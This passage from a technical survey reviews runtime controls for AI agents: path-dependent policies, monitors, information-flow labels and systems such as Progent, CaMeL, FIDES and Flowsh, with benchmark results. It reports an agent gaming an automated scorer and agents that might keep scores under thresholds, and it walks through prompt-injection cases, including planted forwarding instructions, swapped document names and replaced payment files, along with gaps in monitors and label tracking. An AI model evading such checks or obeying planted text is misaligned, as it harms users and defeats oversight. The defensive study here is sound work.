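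Permissions granted this way also need to end. MCP's rules recommend that each new request include the permissions the agent has already asked for, so that it does not lose them. Over a long session, a token for one server can grow to cover everything the agent has needed there. The Frontier Model Forum discusses the opposite policy, in which the agent loses each permission as soon as it has used it, and lists this as an open research question. Recurring work makes that policy difficult. If an agent updates a calendar from the user's mail every morning, the user would soon approve the daily request without thinking. A standing permission for that routine, limited to that calendar, seems a reasonable exception.

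Dissanayaka points out that a user approves access once, and the agent may rely on that approval hundreds of calls later for something the user never pictured. A valid token proves only that somebody granted the access, not that the agent should be using it now.

### When staff go around the controls

If the approved agent keeps refusing ordinary work, employees may paste customer records into a personal account with another AI service, where none of the company's controls apply. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can have this effect. Help Net Security cites 2025 IBM research which found that organisations with a high level of ungoverned AI use paid an average of $670,000 more per breach. Ungoverned tools may not have caused the extra cost, since companies that lose track of their AI tools may also be careless about other things.

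Companies can also discourage workarounds without loosening an agent's limits. OpenAI suggests telling operators which boundary stopped a task and what evidence would justify an exception, so that a refusal leads to a decision instead of a workaround. It also suggests starting with a clearly defined purpose and expanding access as evidence shows that the limits work. Employees have less reason to turn to unapproved services if their agent does three jobs smoothly than if it is supposed to do thirty but stops at every step. A company can block unapproved services on its own network, but not on an employee's phone.

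### Permitted steps in a harmful order

The controls described so far mostly check one request at a time. If the office agent reads one customer's record and emails the contents to another customer, the database and the mail server each receive a request they should allow.

The company can remove one of the two permissions, split the work between agents that cannot call each other, or restrict whom the agent can write to. All of these work, and they may be the right choice for a high-risk agent, but they also block harmless uses of the two permissions together, such as sending customers a copy of their own records. To block only the harmful uses, the mail server or a gateway in front of it would need information about which records the agent had already read, which ordinary access control does not take into account.

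## Rules that depend on what the agent has already done

An agent's execution path is the ordered record of the steps it has taken on a task, including the files and accounts it has opened. A rule is path-dependent if whether it allows the next action depends on earlier actions. Financial firms already followed such rules by hand when computer scientists formalised them in the 1980s.

### The Chinese Wall

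A market analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans should not advise its competitor. This requirement had the force of law in the UK. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned it into a rule that a computer can apply. It groups a firm's files by the company they concern, and groups companies that compete. An analyst may read the files of only one company in each competing group.

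Suppose the system holds files on Bank A, Oil Company A and Oil Company B. A new analyst can open any of them. Once the analyst opens a file on one oil company, the system will refuse files on the other, but it will still allow files on Bank A, which competes with neither. The system keeps a table with a row for each person and a column for each file, marks every file a person opens, and checks that person's row at each new request.

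Fixed permissions can't replace a table of what each person has already read. Brewer and Nash imagine that an analyst falls ill and a manager wants a colleague to take over one of the analyst's companies. Whether this is safe depends on what the colleague has already read, but a list of permissions shows only what the colleague was allowed to read.

Limits on reading also don't stop people from copying confidential information into files that others can read. One analyst may have access to Oil Company A and Bank A, and another to Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first analyst copies Oil Company A's plans into Bank A's files, the second analyst can read them without either analyst opening a forbidden file. Brewer and Nash therefore add a rule that people may write to a company's files only if they cannot read confidential files about any other company.

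This restriction is severe because an analyst who has opened two companies' files can no longer write to either. Kessler pointed out in *On the Chinese Wall Model* (1992) that the original model lets a person write to only one object, and only early on. Kessler proposed a modified version that prevents indirect leaks by building more walls.

A company could apply the same idea to the office agent by treating its customers as competitors. Once the agent had opened account 4417, the database would refuse it access to every other account until the task ended. The company would have to decide whether to track the history of each agent or of the employee using it. Brewer and Nash warn against keeping a separate history for each combination of person and program, because a person could then open competing files through two programs. An employee could similarly get around a rule that tracked each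 agent separately by starting a new agent for each account.

### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping it just before a violation. Such a monitor can base its decision only on the steps so far and the step about to happen, not on what the program will do later or would have done with different data.

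One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It begins in a state where the program may read or send, and the first read moves it to a state where it stops any attempt to send.

Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, a term that predates the field of AI safety and has a narrower meaning. A safety property is a rule for which any violation occurs at a definite point in a single run and can't be undone by anything that happens later. For example, an agent violates a rule against sending messages after a read as soon as it reads and then sends a message.

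The proof follows from the monitor's limits. The monitor checks one run at a time, so the rule it enforces must apply to each run separately. The monitor must also stop a run that is unacceptable so far, even if later steps would have made it acceptable, because the program might halt before taking them. Any rejection must come after a finite number of steps. Any rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property.

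The rule "the agent must eventually answer every customer" is not a safety property, because an answer could still come however long a customer has waited. In Schneider's example from online commerce, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver.

Rules about information are even harder to enforce. An email reveals a salary if a different salary would have led to a different email, but a monitor observes only the actual run, so it cannot check this. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking all email once the agent has opened the payroll file. That prevents the leak but also blocks emails that reveal nothing.

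Some safety properties are unenforceable too. A monitor cannot guarantee that nobody waits more than ten seconds, because it can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this precise by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor that controls logins can refuse them for three minutes after a failure, but it cannot ensure that a delivery follows every request within three minutes.

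Schneider's result also depends on two conditions that are important for agents. Every relevant step must pass through the monitor, and the monitored program must not be able to tamper with the monitor. A rule in the system prompt meets neither condition. A harness may also shorten the prompt, so the monitor needs its own record of the history that the model cannot alter.

### A score for the next action

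Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose path-dependent rules that cover all of an organisation's agents. The paper, subtitled "Policies on Paths", is conceptual and reports no experiment. It defines a policy as a function

π(A, P, s*, Σ)

that returns a number from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that the agent's next action would violate the policy. The function has four inputs:

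- A is the agent's identity, with registered details such as its owner, purpose and risk class.
- P is the path so far, with the type, input and output of each completed step.
- s* is the proposed action and its input, such as an email with its recipient and text. Its result is still unknown.
- Σ is a record shared across the organisation's agents, showing for example which of them have opened confidential data about a pending deal.

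The same inputs must always produce the same number, so that an auditor can later reproduce any decision.

Ordinary access control is a special case of such a policy. It returns 0 if the agent may take that type of action and 1 if it may not, and it ignores P and Σ. Kaptein and colleagues' version also ignores the action's input, so it does not fully describe the refund system in the previous section, where the payment service checks the account and the amount. The refund system still ignores the agent's history, however. A system prompt is not a policy in this sense because it does not evaluate actions.

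Most rules need only a short summary of the path, with facts such as the highest sensitivity of any data read so far, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps taken. The policy engine, the software that applies the rules, updates this summary after each step. One of the paper's rules blocks external actions by a high-risk agent unless the path includes a person's approval. A similar rule could block the subscription renewal because no matching invoice comes before it in the path.

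Suppose an agent has read a contract with a sensitivity of 3 on a scale that ends at 5, and now proposes an email to an outside address. The paper includes a data rule for this situation, which divides the highest sensitivity read so far by the top of the scale and returns 3/5 = 0.6. It also has a length rule, whose score rises in proportion to the number of steps taken. If the agent has completed 10 steps out of a permitted 50, the length rule returns 0.2. The engine combines the two into the probability that the email violates at least one rule:

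1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.2) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68.

Based on the score, the organisation can have the engine let the action through, pause the agent for a correction or a person's approval, or block the action and end the task. If the organisation pauses agents at scores above 0.5 and blocks actions at scores above 0.9, this email waits for approval. If the agent had read nothing more sensitive than level 1, the data rule would have returned 0.2, the combined score would have been 0.36, and the engine would have let the email through.

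### Testing the formula

Multiplying 0.4 by 0.8 gives the probability that the email violates neither rule only if the two violations are independent. The chance of at least one violation is 0.6 if every email that violates the length rule also violates the data rule, and 0.8 if no email violates both. If the relationship between the rules is unknown, the chance could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8.

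Overlapping rules make the error worse. If the legal and security departments each add the same data rule, its contribution rises from 0.6 to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, although the second copy adds no information about the email. Ten rules that each return 0.1 combine to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65, which is more than the 0.6 from a single data rule. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores could together block an action that no single rule would block. They advise running each new rule without enforcement at first to see what it would have stopped.

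The scores are also not really probabilities, so dividing 3 by 5 does not show that 60% of such emails would be violations. To calibrate the scores, an organisation would need many past paths in which people had marked the violations, and Kaptein and colleagues say that such data doesn't yet exist at the necessary scale. Kyvvu, a company Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with, has built a policy engine on this framework, and the engine treats the scores as measures of severity.

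None of this affects rules that return only 0 or 1, which, according to the paper, most rules will probably do. For these rules, the formula gives 1 if the action violates any of them and 0 otherwise, whether or not the violations are independent.

The paper's method for scoring whole tasks has a different fault. Kaptein and colleagues give each task the score of its last step, and ask the organisation to keep the expected total across all its agents below a fixed budget. They argue that the last score reflects the history because every rule can take the path into account. But the data rule returns 0 unless the proposed action itself sends data outside, so a task that sends data outside at an earlier step can still score 0 on that rule.

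If the organisation lets the email through and the agent finishes two steps later with a message to the employee, the data rule returns 0 and the length rule returns 12/50. The task's final score is then 0.24, even though the email scored 0.68. If the engine had ended the task instead of sending the email, the final score would have been 0.68, because a terminated task keeps the score of the step at which it stopped. Taken literally, the budget counts the prevented email as worse than the sent one. Recording the highest score among the actions that went ahead would fix most of this problem.

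### Systems that check each action

Several working systems check an agent's actions against rules as it runs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, conditions and a response. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or have the model reconsider. Conditions can refer to the agent's whole path so far, although many published examples concern only the current action.

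Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky requests and report that hand-written rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe runs. But in their results by category, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the requested flaw. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless, and let those run. They wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the result is weak evidence of how well the rules would catch risks that nobody has described.

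OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules based on a tenth of the cases. On the remaining cases, its rules caught 87% of the risky code. Some were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad. For example, one rule for a household robot banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a new set of rules for each task. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial rules allow the agent only to search for that email. To carry out the list, the agent must summarize the user's recent mail and post the summary to the user's account on the chat service Slack, so the model proposes allowing it to read mail, look up the account and post. After the agent has looked up the account name, the model restricts posting to that account.

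One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which might trick the model into proposing permission to send email. Progent checks each new policy with a solver, a conventional program that can determine whether the policy allows anything the old one did not. It adopts narrower policies automatically but requires approval for any expansion, either from a person or through a fixed setting.

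Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. In both tests the approver accepted every policy expansion, to simulate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the improvement came from the rules the model wrote. With a careful person as approver, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo. Only 6% of policy updates there were expansions, so that person would have had few decisions to make.

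Shi and colleagues also tried three kinds of attack designed to make the model loosen its rules, and the attacks' success rates rose only slightly. These tests are better evidence than a fixed list of attacks, though a more persistent attacker might succeed more often. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's results could loosen Progent's rules during an update, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. The solver will catch the loosening, but that helps only if the approver then rejects the update. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted actions, such as steering the agent towards one hotel among several legitimate choices.

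Designs from 2026 are broader but have less evidence behind them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) makes session history an explicit part of each decision, so an agent that has read confidential material can lose the right to send data outside. The design checks the agent at seven points, from forming a plan to writing the audit record. Besides allowing or refusing an action, it can change the action's details, narrow the agent's permissions or reverse a completed step. Tallam tested the decision engine but not the full system with a live agent.

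In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) describe a product from their company, Aurite AI, that is in private pilots. The agent's software asks a central service for permission before each action, and customers define the actions and the policies. If an agent attempts an undefined action, the service refuses it and records the action's name so that an operator can decide whether to add it. The rules they describe take into account an action and its details, but not what came before it.

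| System | What it intercepts | Who writes the rules | Reported blocking | Task completion | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, by Wang and colleagues | The agent's loop, before and after each action and at the end | People or a model | Over 90% of unsafe code runs | Safe robot tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | 1 to 3 milliseconds to evaluate a rule |
| Progent, by Shi and colleagues | Each tool call | A model, with optional fixed rules from people | Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo | Largely maintained, shown in charts | Not reported |
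| Framework by Kaptein and colleagues | Each step before it runs | The organisation, from templates | No experiment | No experiment | No experiment |
| Architecture by Tallam | Seven points in the agent's work | The organisation, in an extended policy language | Not tested with a live agent | Not tested with a live agent | Under 10 microseconds per decision |
| Service by Oswal and Cadeddu | Each action before it runs | The customer | Not measured | Not measured | No figure given |

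The blocking figures for AgentSpec and Progent are not comparable. Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on openly risky requests, while Shi and colleagues tested Progent on harmless requests with attacks hidden in the data. Both teams used models that are now old.

Evaluating a rule takes very little time compared with the 25 seconds that AgentSpec's coding agent needed on average for a task. Other parts of the system can add more delay. Oswal and Cadeddu's service adds a network trip and a write to permanent storage before every action, and a rule that requires approval makes the action wait until a person gives it. All actions are also blocked when their service is unavailable, so an outage stops every agent that depends on it.

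### Actions that miss the checkpoint

Schneider's rule against sending after reading works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending, and some may be hard to find. A rule that covered only email would not have applied to the ticket field in the Now Assist case.

Agents that can run code are especially difficult to monitor. An agent may write a script that reads a file and contacts an outside server, and a monitor that treats the script as one step records neither action. Kaptein and colleagues suggest running such scripts in a sandbox that reports each operation separately. Progent can also miss actions when a user installs it as a proxy between an existing agent and its outside tools, because it cannot check tools built into the agent. Path-dependent rules therefore need the sandboxes and network boundaries described in the previous section, which keep agents from bypassing the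 checkpoint.

Some companies use an agent that another firm operates and receive only a log of what it did. In Basin and colleagues' terms, these companies can observe every action but cannot prevent any. They can still use path-dependent rules to help find violations afterwards.

A checkpoint can also fail without anyone noticing. Oswal and Cadeddu found that one of their own components for verifying records had verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. A company can guard against this by regularly submitting a forbidden test action and confirming that the checkpoint blocks it.

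Kaptein and colleagues also assume that agents do not plan ways around the rules. In March 2026 they called this assumption reasonable for current agents but fragile, since an agent that learned its own scores might keep every step below the threshold and still reach a forbidden result. The assumption looked weaker by July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked.

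### Violations spread over several agents

Brewer and Nash's two analysts leaked information through a shared file, though neither opened a forbidden one. Kaptein and colleagues describe a similar problem at a bank with one agent on the advisory side and another on the trading side. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal, then delegates a task to the trading agent, whose reply may contain related information. Each agent's path looks acceptable on its own, and only the shared record, Σ, shows that confidential information may have crossed the barrier between the two sides.

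The shared record has to be up to date to be useful, but Kyvvu's engine allows a short lag before every part of the system has the latest version. If the advisory agent opens the deal file and delegates the task a moment later, the engine may approve the delegation using an old record that doesn't yet show that the agent opened the file. The engine could instead wait until all copies agree, but this would delay every agent subject to the rule.

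Delegation creates a related problem, because the helper has its own path. Suppose an agent has read level 3 data and delegates part of its task to a helper that reads a level 5 file. If the helper doesn't pass its history back to the first agent, the data rule will still return 0.6 for an outside email, when it should return 1. Kaptein and colleagues recommend passing back at least the highest sensitivity level and any barriers involved. They leave open how much a violation by the helper should count against the agent that delegated the task.

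### Wrong labels and blocked work

The data rule depends on accurate sensitivity labels. If someone labels the contract 0 by mistake, the rule returns 0 and the email goes out. Agents also produce new data that may have no label. An agent might summarise a confidential contract in a notes file on Monday and read the notes on Tuesday, when its path is empty again. Unless the notes inherited the contract's label, the rule won't stop the agent from emailing them to someone outside.

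Even with correct labels, these rules can block too much. The path shows that the agent opened the payroll file, but not whether a later email contains anything from it. Under a strict rule against sending email after reading the file, an office agent that checks one salary could not email a restaurant for the rest of the session. The effect was smaller in AgentSpec's robot tests, where completion of safe tasks fell by 4.4 percentage points, or about one in thirteen of the tasks the agent could complete without the rules.

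A company can block fewer harmless emails by sending doubtful ones to a person for approval. It can also start a new session after the sensitive work, provided that no notes or memory carry over. To let the restaurant email through automatically and still stop the salary from being sent, the system would have to track which data went into each message, using labels that follow the data through every step.

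## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

Information-flow control labels data by origin and sensitivity, then uses those labels to restrict where the data can go and what it can influence. The idea dates from the 1970s. For agents, researchers usually give each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data came from a trusted or untrusted source, and the other records whether it is public or secret. An employee's request to the office agent is trusted, a stranger's email is untrusted, and the payroll file is secret.

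When an agent combines data, the result takes the strictest trust label and the strictest secrecy label among its sources. A summary of a trusted, secret file and an untrusted, public web page is untrusted and secret. A secrecy label can also be a list of people who may read the data, in which case only people on every source's list may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about the company's prototypes, gives an example in which labels prevent a leak even though nobody has attacked the agent. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails, including one from Priya that previews the quarterly sales figures and one from Marco, who would like to know the figures but may not see them yet. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco may read the second. Only Alex may therefore read a reply based on both, so the agent cannot send it to Marco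 on its own.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two rules that software can check before each tool call. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if all the data that led to it is trusted. The second allows data to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it. A company can require both rules, or let a tool that sends data satisfy either one. If either is enough, an employee can deliberately share a secret through the agent, but planted text cannot make the agent share it.

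### Labels and language models

These rules are hard to apply to a language model because it computes each token from its whole prompt. The safe assumption is that everything in the prompt influenced everything the model writes. Once the office agent has read the payroll file, its email to the restaurant counts as secret, so labels alone block as much as the strict rule against sending after reading. Likewise, once the agent has read one stranger's email, all its later decisions count as untrusted.

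Costa and colleagues tested label checks on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without the checks, 152 attacks on an ordinary agent succeeded. The checks stopped all of them, but the share of banking tasks the agent completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, and the share of Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20%. The share of travel tasks completed barely fell, because many of them use tools that the rules allow even after the agent has read untrusted text.

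The remedy is to keep such data out of the main model's prompt. In 2023 Willison proposed using a privileged model that plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools. Its answers are stored in named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents. An agent that handles a salary this way can still email the restaurant, because the salary never enters the prompt that produces the email.

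### CaMeL and the document for Bob

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built on Willison's idea in CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension, describes how CaMeL works. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A conventional software interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers.

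Suppose an employee tells the office agent, "Send Bob the document he asked for." The privileged model might write a program with these steps:

1. Find Bob's latest email.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the name of the document that the email requests.
3. Fetch the document with that name.
4. Look up Bob's address in the company's contact list.
5. Email the document to that address.

The program is complete before any model reads the email. If the email contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, it may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only return a value for step 2, and no step in the program forwards the inbox. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally analyzes two-model agents and also finds that an injection cannot add a tool call.

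Hostile text can still change the document's name. Someone who has taken over Bob's account might get the quarantined model to return "salary review" instead of "meeting agenda", and the program would then fetch the salary review. Before step 5, the interpreter checks who may read that file and blocks the send if Bob isn't allowed to, but if he is, the wrong document goes out. Hostile text can't change the recipient because the address comes from the contact list. If the program took the address from the email instead, hostile text could change that too, and only the reader tags would protect the document.

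The tags do not prevent tampering with content that the recipient is allowed to read. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that emails a user's schedule to the user's boss. An attacker who plants text in the calendar cannot redirect the email but can rewrite the whole message.

Tracking every value is harder to get right than separating the two models, and CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found them by studying its interpreter in *The LLMbda Calculus*. First, a program can reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. Suppose a variable starts as "yes" and the program changes it to "no" only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays "yes" and CaMeL never marks it as secret, even though its value now reveals that the balance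 is high. Second, CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop that its tracking does not cover, and each blocked attempt can reveal a little about the secret that caused the block. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents working together, has the first gap too and leaves it for future work.

### FIDES and more flexible plans

CaMeL's program has to cover whatever the agent may find. If Bob's email asks for a meeting instead of a document, the five steps are useless. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary loop in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. It puts a tool's result into a variable only when reading the result would make the prompt's label stricter. The planning model can pass the variable on unread or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, but then the whole prompt becomes untrusted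 and the agent loses access to consequential actions.

Short answers offer a compromise. If a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar, the quarantined model can answer "yes" or "no", and the planning model sees only that word. If the answer is "yes", the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. Costa and colleagues suggest that a company could let such an answer influence an action, since one word leaves little room for a planted instruction. An attacker could still put an unwanted meeting in the calendar.

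FIDES gives up some secrecy in return for this flexibility. It tracks data that the agent copies into a message, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing such inferences would essentially mean forbidding any outgoing call after the agent has read a secret.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they describe six patterns for agents with narrower jobs. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They illustrate the patterns with ten case studies rather than benchmark scores.

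| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent cannot act on what it finds |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside data | The plan cannot change, and hostile text can still alter what the calls contain |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as whether it is an invoice | No model can compare the full documents, and a hostile file can still pass itself off as an invoice |
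| Dual model | A quarantined model reads and a privileged model acts | The acting model cannot respond freely to what the text says |
| Code then execute | The model writes a full program first, as in CaMeL | The program must anticipate every case |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The reply cannot draw on the wording of the request |

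A company can build the first pattern in an afternoon for a help desk that only hands out links, but the office agent needs at least the fourth pattern.

### Completion, attacks and cost

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs with the label checks off and 18 with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 runs with the checks off and 18 with them on. In the attacked runs that finished, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded with the checks off and none of 588 with them on.

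The separation between planning and reading therefore stopped nearly all the attacks. The checks stopped the last few but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. These results overstate the protection that separation provides, because in 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needed a step that no sensible program for that task would contain. The protection also depends on the program. When the task was to follow a file's instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a program that carried out whatever the file requested, so planted text could again direct the agent's actions.

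The table compares results on the same banking tasks.

| System | Model | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on | Successful attacks, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, by Costa and colleagues | GPT-4o | 98.8% | 37.5% | 0 |
| FIDES, by Costa and colleagues | GPT-4o | 65.0% | 52.5% | 0 |
| CaMeL, rerun by Garby and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% | 0 |
| Randori, by Garby and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Checks always on | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |

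The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because the models and labels differ and 16 tasks leave margins of error of around 20 percentage points or more. In every row, though, agents complete fewer tasks with the checks on. Garby and colleagues cite a similar fall, from 15 to 8 of the 21 Slack tasks in AgentDojo, for a system described in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026). CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

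Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built, avoids much of the loss in completed runs because its program can declare, before the agent reads anything hostile, that it will trust particular outside data. For example, if the task is to pay a bill in a file, the program can accept that file's contents. Without such exceptions, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

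Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that scores like those in the table reflect the drawbacks of labels but not their main benefit, which is that people have to approve fewer actions. A company worried about injection would have a person approve every payment an unprotected agent makes, and labels show which approvals are unnecessary. With OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals over all the tasks it completed. Label checks reduced this to 32, and FIDES to 19, while the agents completed about as many tasks. The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, also gives the planning model the labels and rules so that it can avoid plans that break the rules. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19 approvals and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed 37 and completed 75.7%.

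### A shell that tracks its files

All of these systems depend on each tool having a clear purpose, such as sending an email. But many agents mainly use a shell, and nobody can reliably work out a shell command's effects from its text. *Flowsh*, by Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), mostly at Microsoft, is a prototype shell that monitors what a command actually does.

Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox and records which files it opens and which sites it contacts. It combines the labels of everything the command has read into one label. If the command tries to contact a site that may not receive data with that label, Flowsh blocks the request. Flowsh holds file changes in a temporary layer until the command ends, then applies the ones the rules allow and leaves the rest for the user to decide. It also stores labels with the files, so notes on a confidential contract still carry the contract's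 restrictions the next day.

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol, a current model, on 17 office tasks they wrote and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of shell work. They compared it with an unrestricted shell in two settings. In the first, a simulated user approved every harmless request and refused every harmful one, and the unrestricted shell needed approval whenever safety could not be guaranteed. In the second, nobody was available to approve requests.

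| | Unrestricted shell | Flowsh |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks completed, with approver | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Approvals per completed office task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed, with approver | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Approvals per completed Terminal-Bench task | 9.7 | 0.4 |
| Office tasks completed, no approver | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed, no approver | 77.9% | 61.8% |
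| Successful attacks, no approver | 51 of 51 | 0 of 40 |

The attack test is stricter than AgentDojo's because Kim and colleagues assumed that once planted text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote. The model's training therefore did not contribute to the result of zero successful attacks, and a cleverer injection of the same kind would not have changed it. The result does depend on correct labels and on the 19 attack scenarios the researchers chose.

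Without an approver, Flowsh completed all 24 office-task runs in which the data was entirely trusted or entirely public, but only 6 of the 27 that needed both untrusted and secret data. Adding the ability to communicate externally to that combination produces the trifecta that Willison warns against. A company whose agents rarely mix untrusted and secret data would lose few tasks by adopting such a system.

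Flowsh made completed tasks take 17% to 34% longer and use 17% to 55% more tokens. On Terminal-Bench, 21 of its failures occurred because the prototype ends every background process when a command finishes, which using labels does not require.

### Early products

Microsoft has begun to ship this technique. In May, its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. The company also worked with GitHub to have GitHub's official MCP server label material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. An agent that has read both cannot post to a public page by itself, which blocks the attack described earlier, in which private code is stolen through public comments.

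Customers have to switch these labels on. Support in Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the command line, is experimental and covers only selected tools from that one server. Microsoft has published the designs and prototypes but no figures on how they perform for customers.

### When the plan depends on the text

No program written before an agent reads Bob's email can fulfil an ordinary request such as "Do what Bob asks in his email". *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes. It introduced a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require such changes and include outside instructions the agent needs to follow, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first. CaMeL completed far fewer tasks there, and none of the nine defences compared was good enough for practical use. The result shows how CaMeL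 fails, but because every task requires a change of plan, it doesn't measure how often CaMeL would fail in an average office.

That frequency depends on the work and on how it is counted. Costa and colleagues use a broader definition, counting any task where the right actions or answer depend on what the tools return. They find that such tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's general office work but 44% of its banking tasks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of defences, finds that systems which isolate the planner either fail at these tasks or need a person's help. *Language-Based Agent Control* describes a compromise in which a helper agent may read untrusted text and call tools, but only those that the text's label permits.

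Rules are harder to write for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that a rule can refer to a payment tool, but what a click does depends on what is under the pointer.

Labels that record where data came from do not define which actions belong to an agent's task. A rule against acting on untrusted data would stop the invoice agent from making the unapproved subscription renewal, because the expiry notice comes from an outside vendor. But the rule would also stop the agent from paying any ordinary invoice, since those come from outside vendors too.

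### False data and missing labels

In the two attacks that succeeded against Randori, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The attacks contained no instruction to depart from the task, and the agent paid the attacker by doing what the user asked. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks they aimed to stop. Labels record where data came from but not whether it is true, so the purchase-order check described earlier offers better protection for invoices.

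Labels can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues knew which fields AgentDojo attacks target and marked all of them as untrusted, whereas a company has to guess where hostile text could appear. Even rules that seem sensible can mislabel data. A rule similar to GitHub's, which treats private repositories as trusted, would have marked the planted ticket in the Now Assist case as trusted.

When an agent works across several services, more labels have to be guessed. If the office agent copies a customer's complaint from an email into the customer database and reads it back a week later, the database has to return the "untrusted" label along with the text, but most services have nowhere to store labels. Microsoft offers a gateway that adds labels to services without them, but for each tool somebody has to specify the format of its results, write a function that assigns labels and choose a rule. Microsoft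 plans to propose a common format to the developers of MCP, which would at least let services exchange labels.

### Users who approve everything

When a rule blocks something the user wants, these systems usually ask the user, and their guarantees then depend on the answer. In the tests with an approver, Flowsh stopped all 45 attacks because the simulated user refused the harmful requests. A user who approved every request would have let the attacks through.

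Fewer requests should help, since people who see many prompts tend to stop reading them. In 39 of those 45 runs, Flowsh's first request was for the attack itself, so no earlier harmless requests had worn down the user's attention. The request can also show which private data would go to which site, unlike a bare command. Kim and colleagues have not tested whether real users make better decisions with this information.

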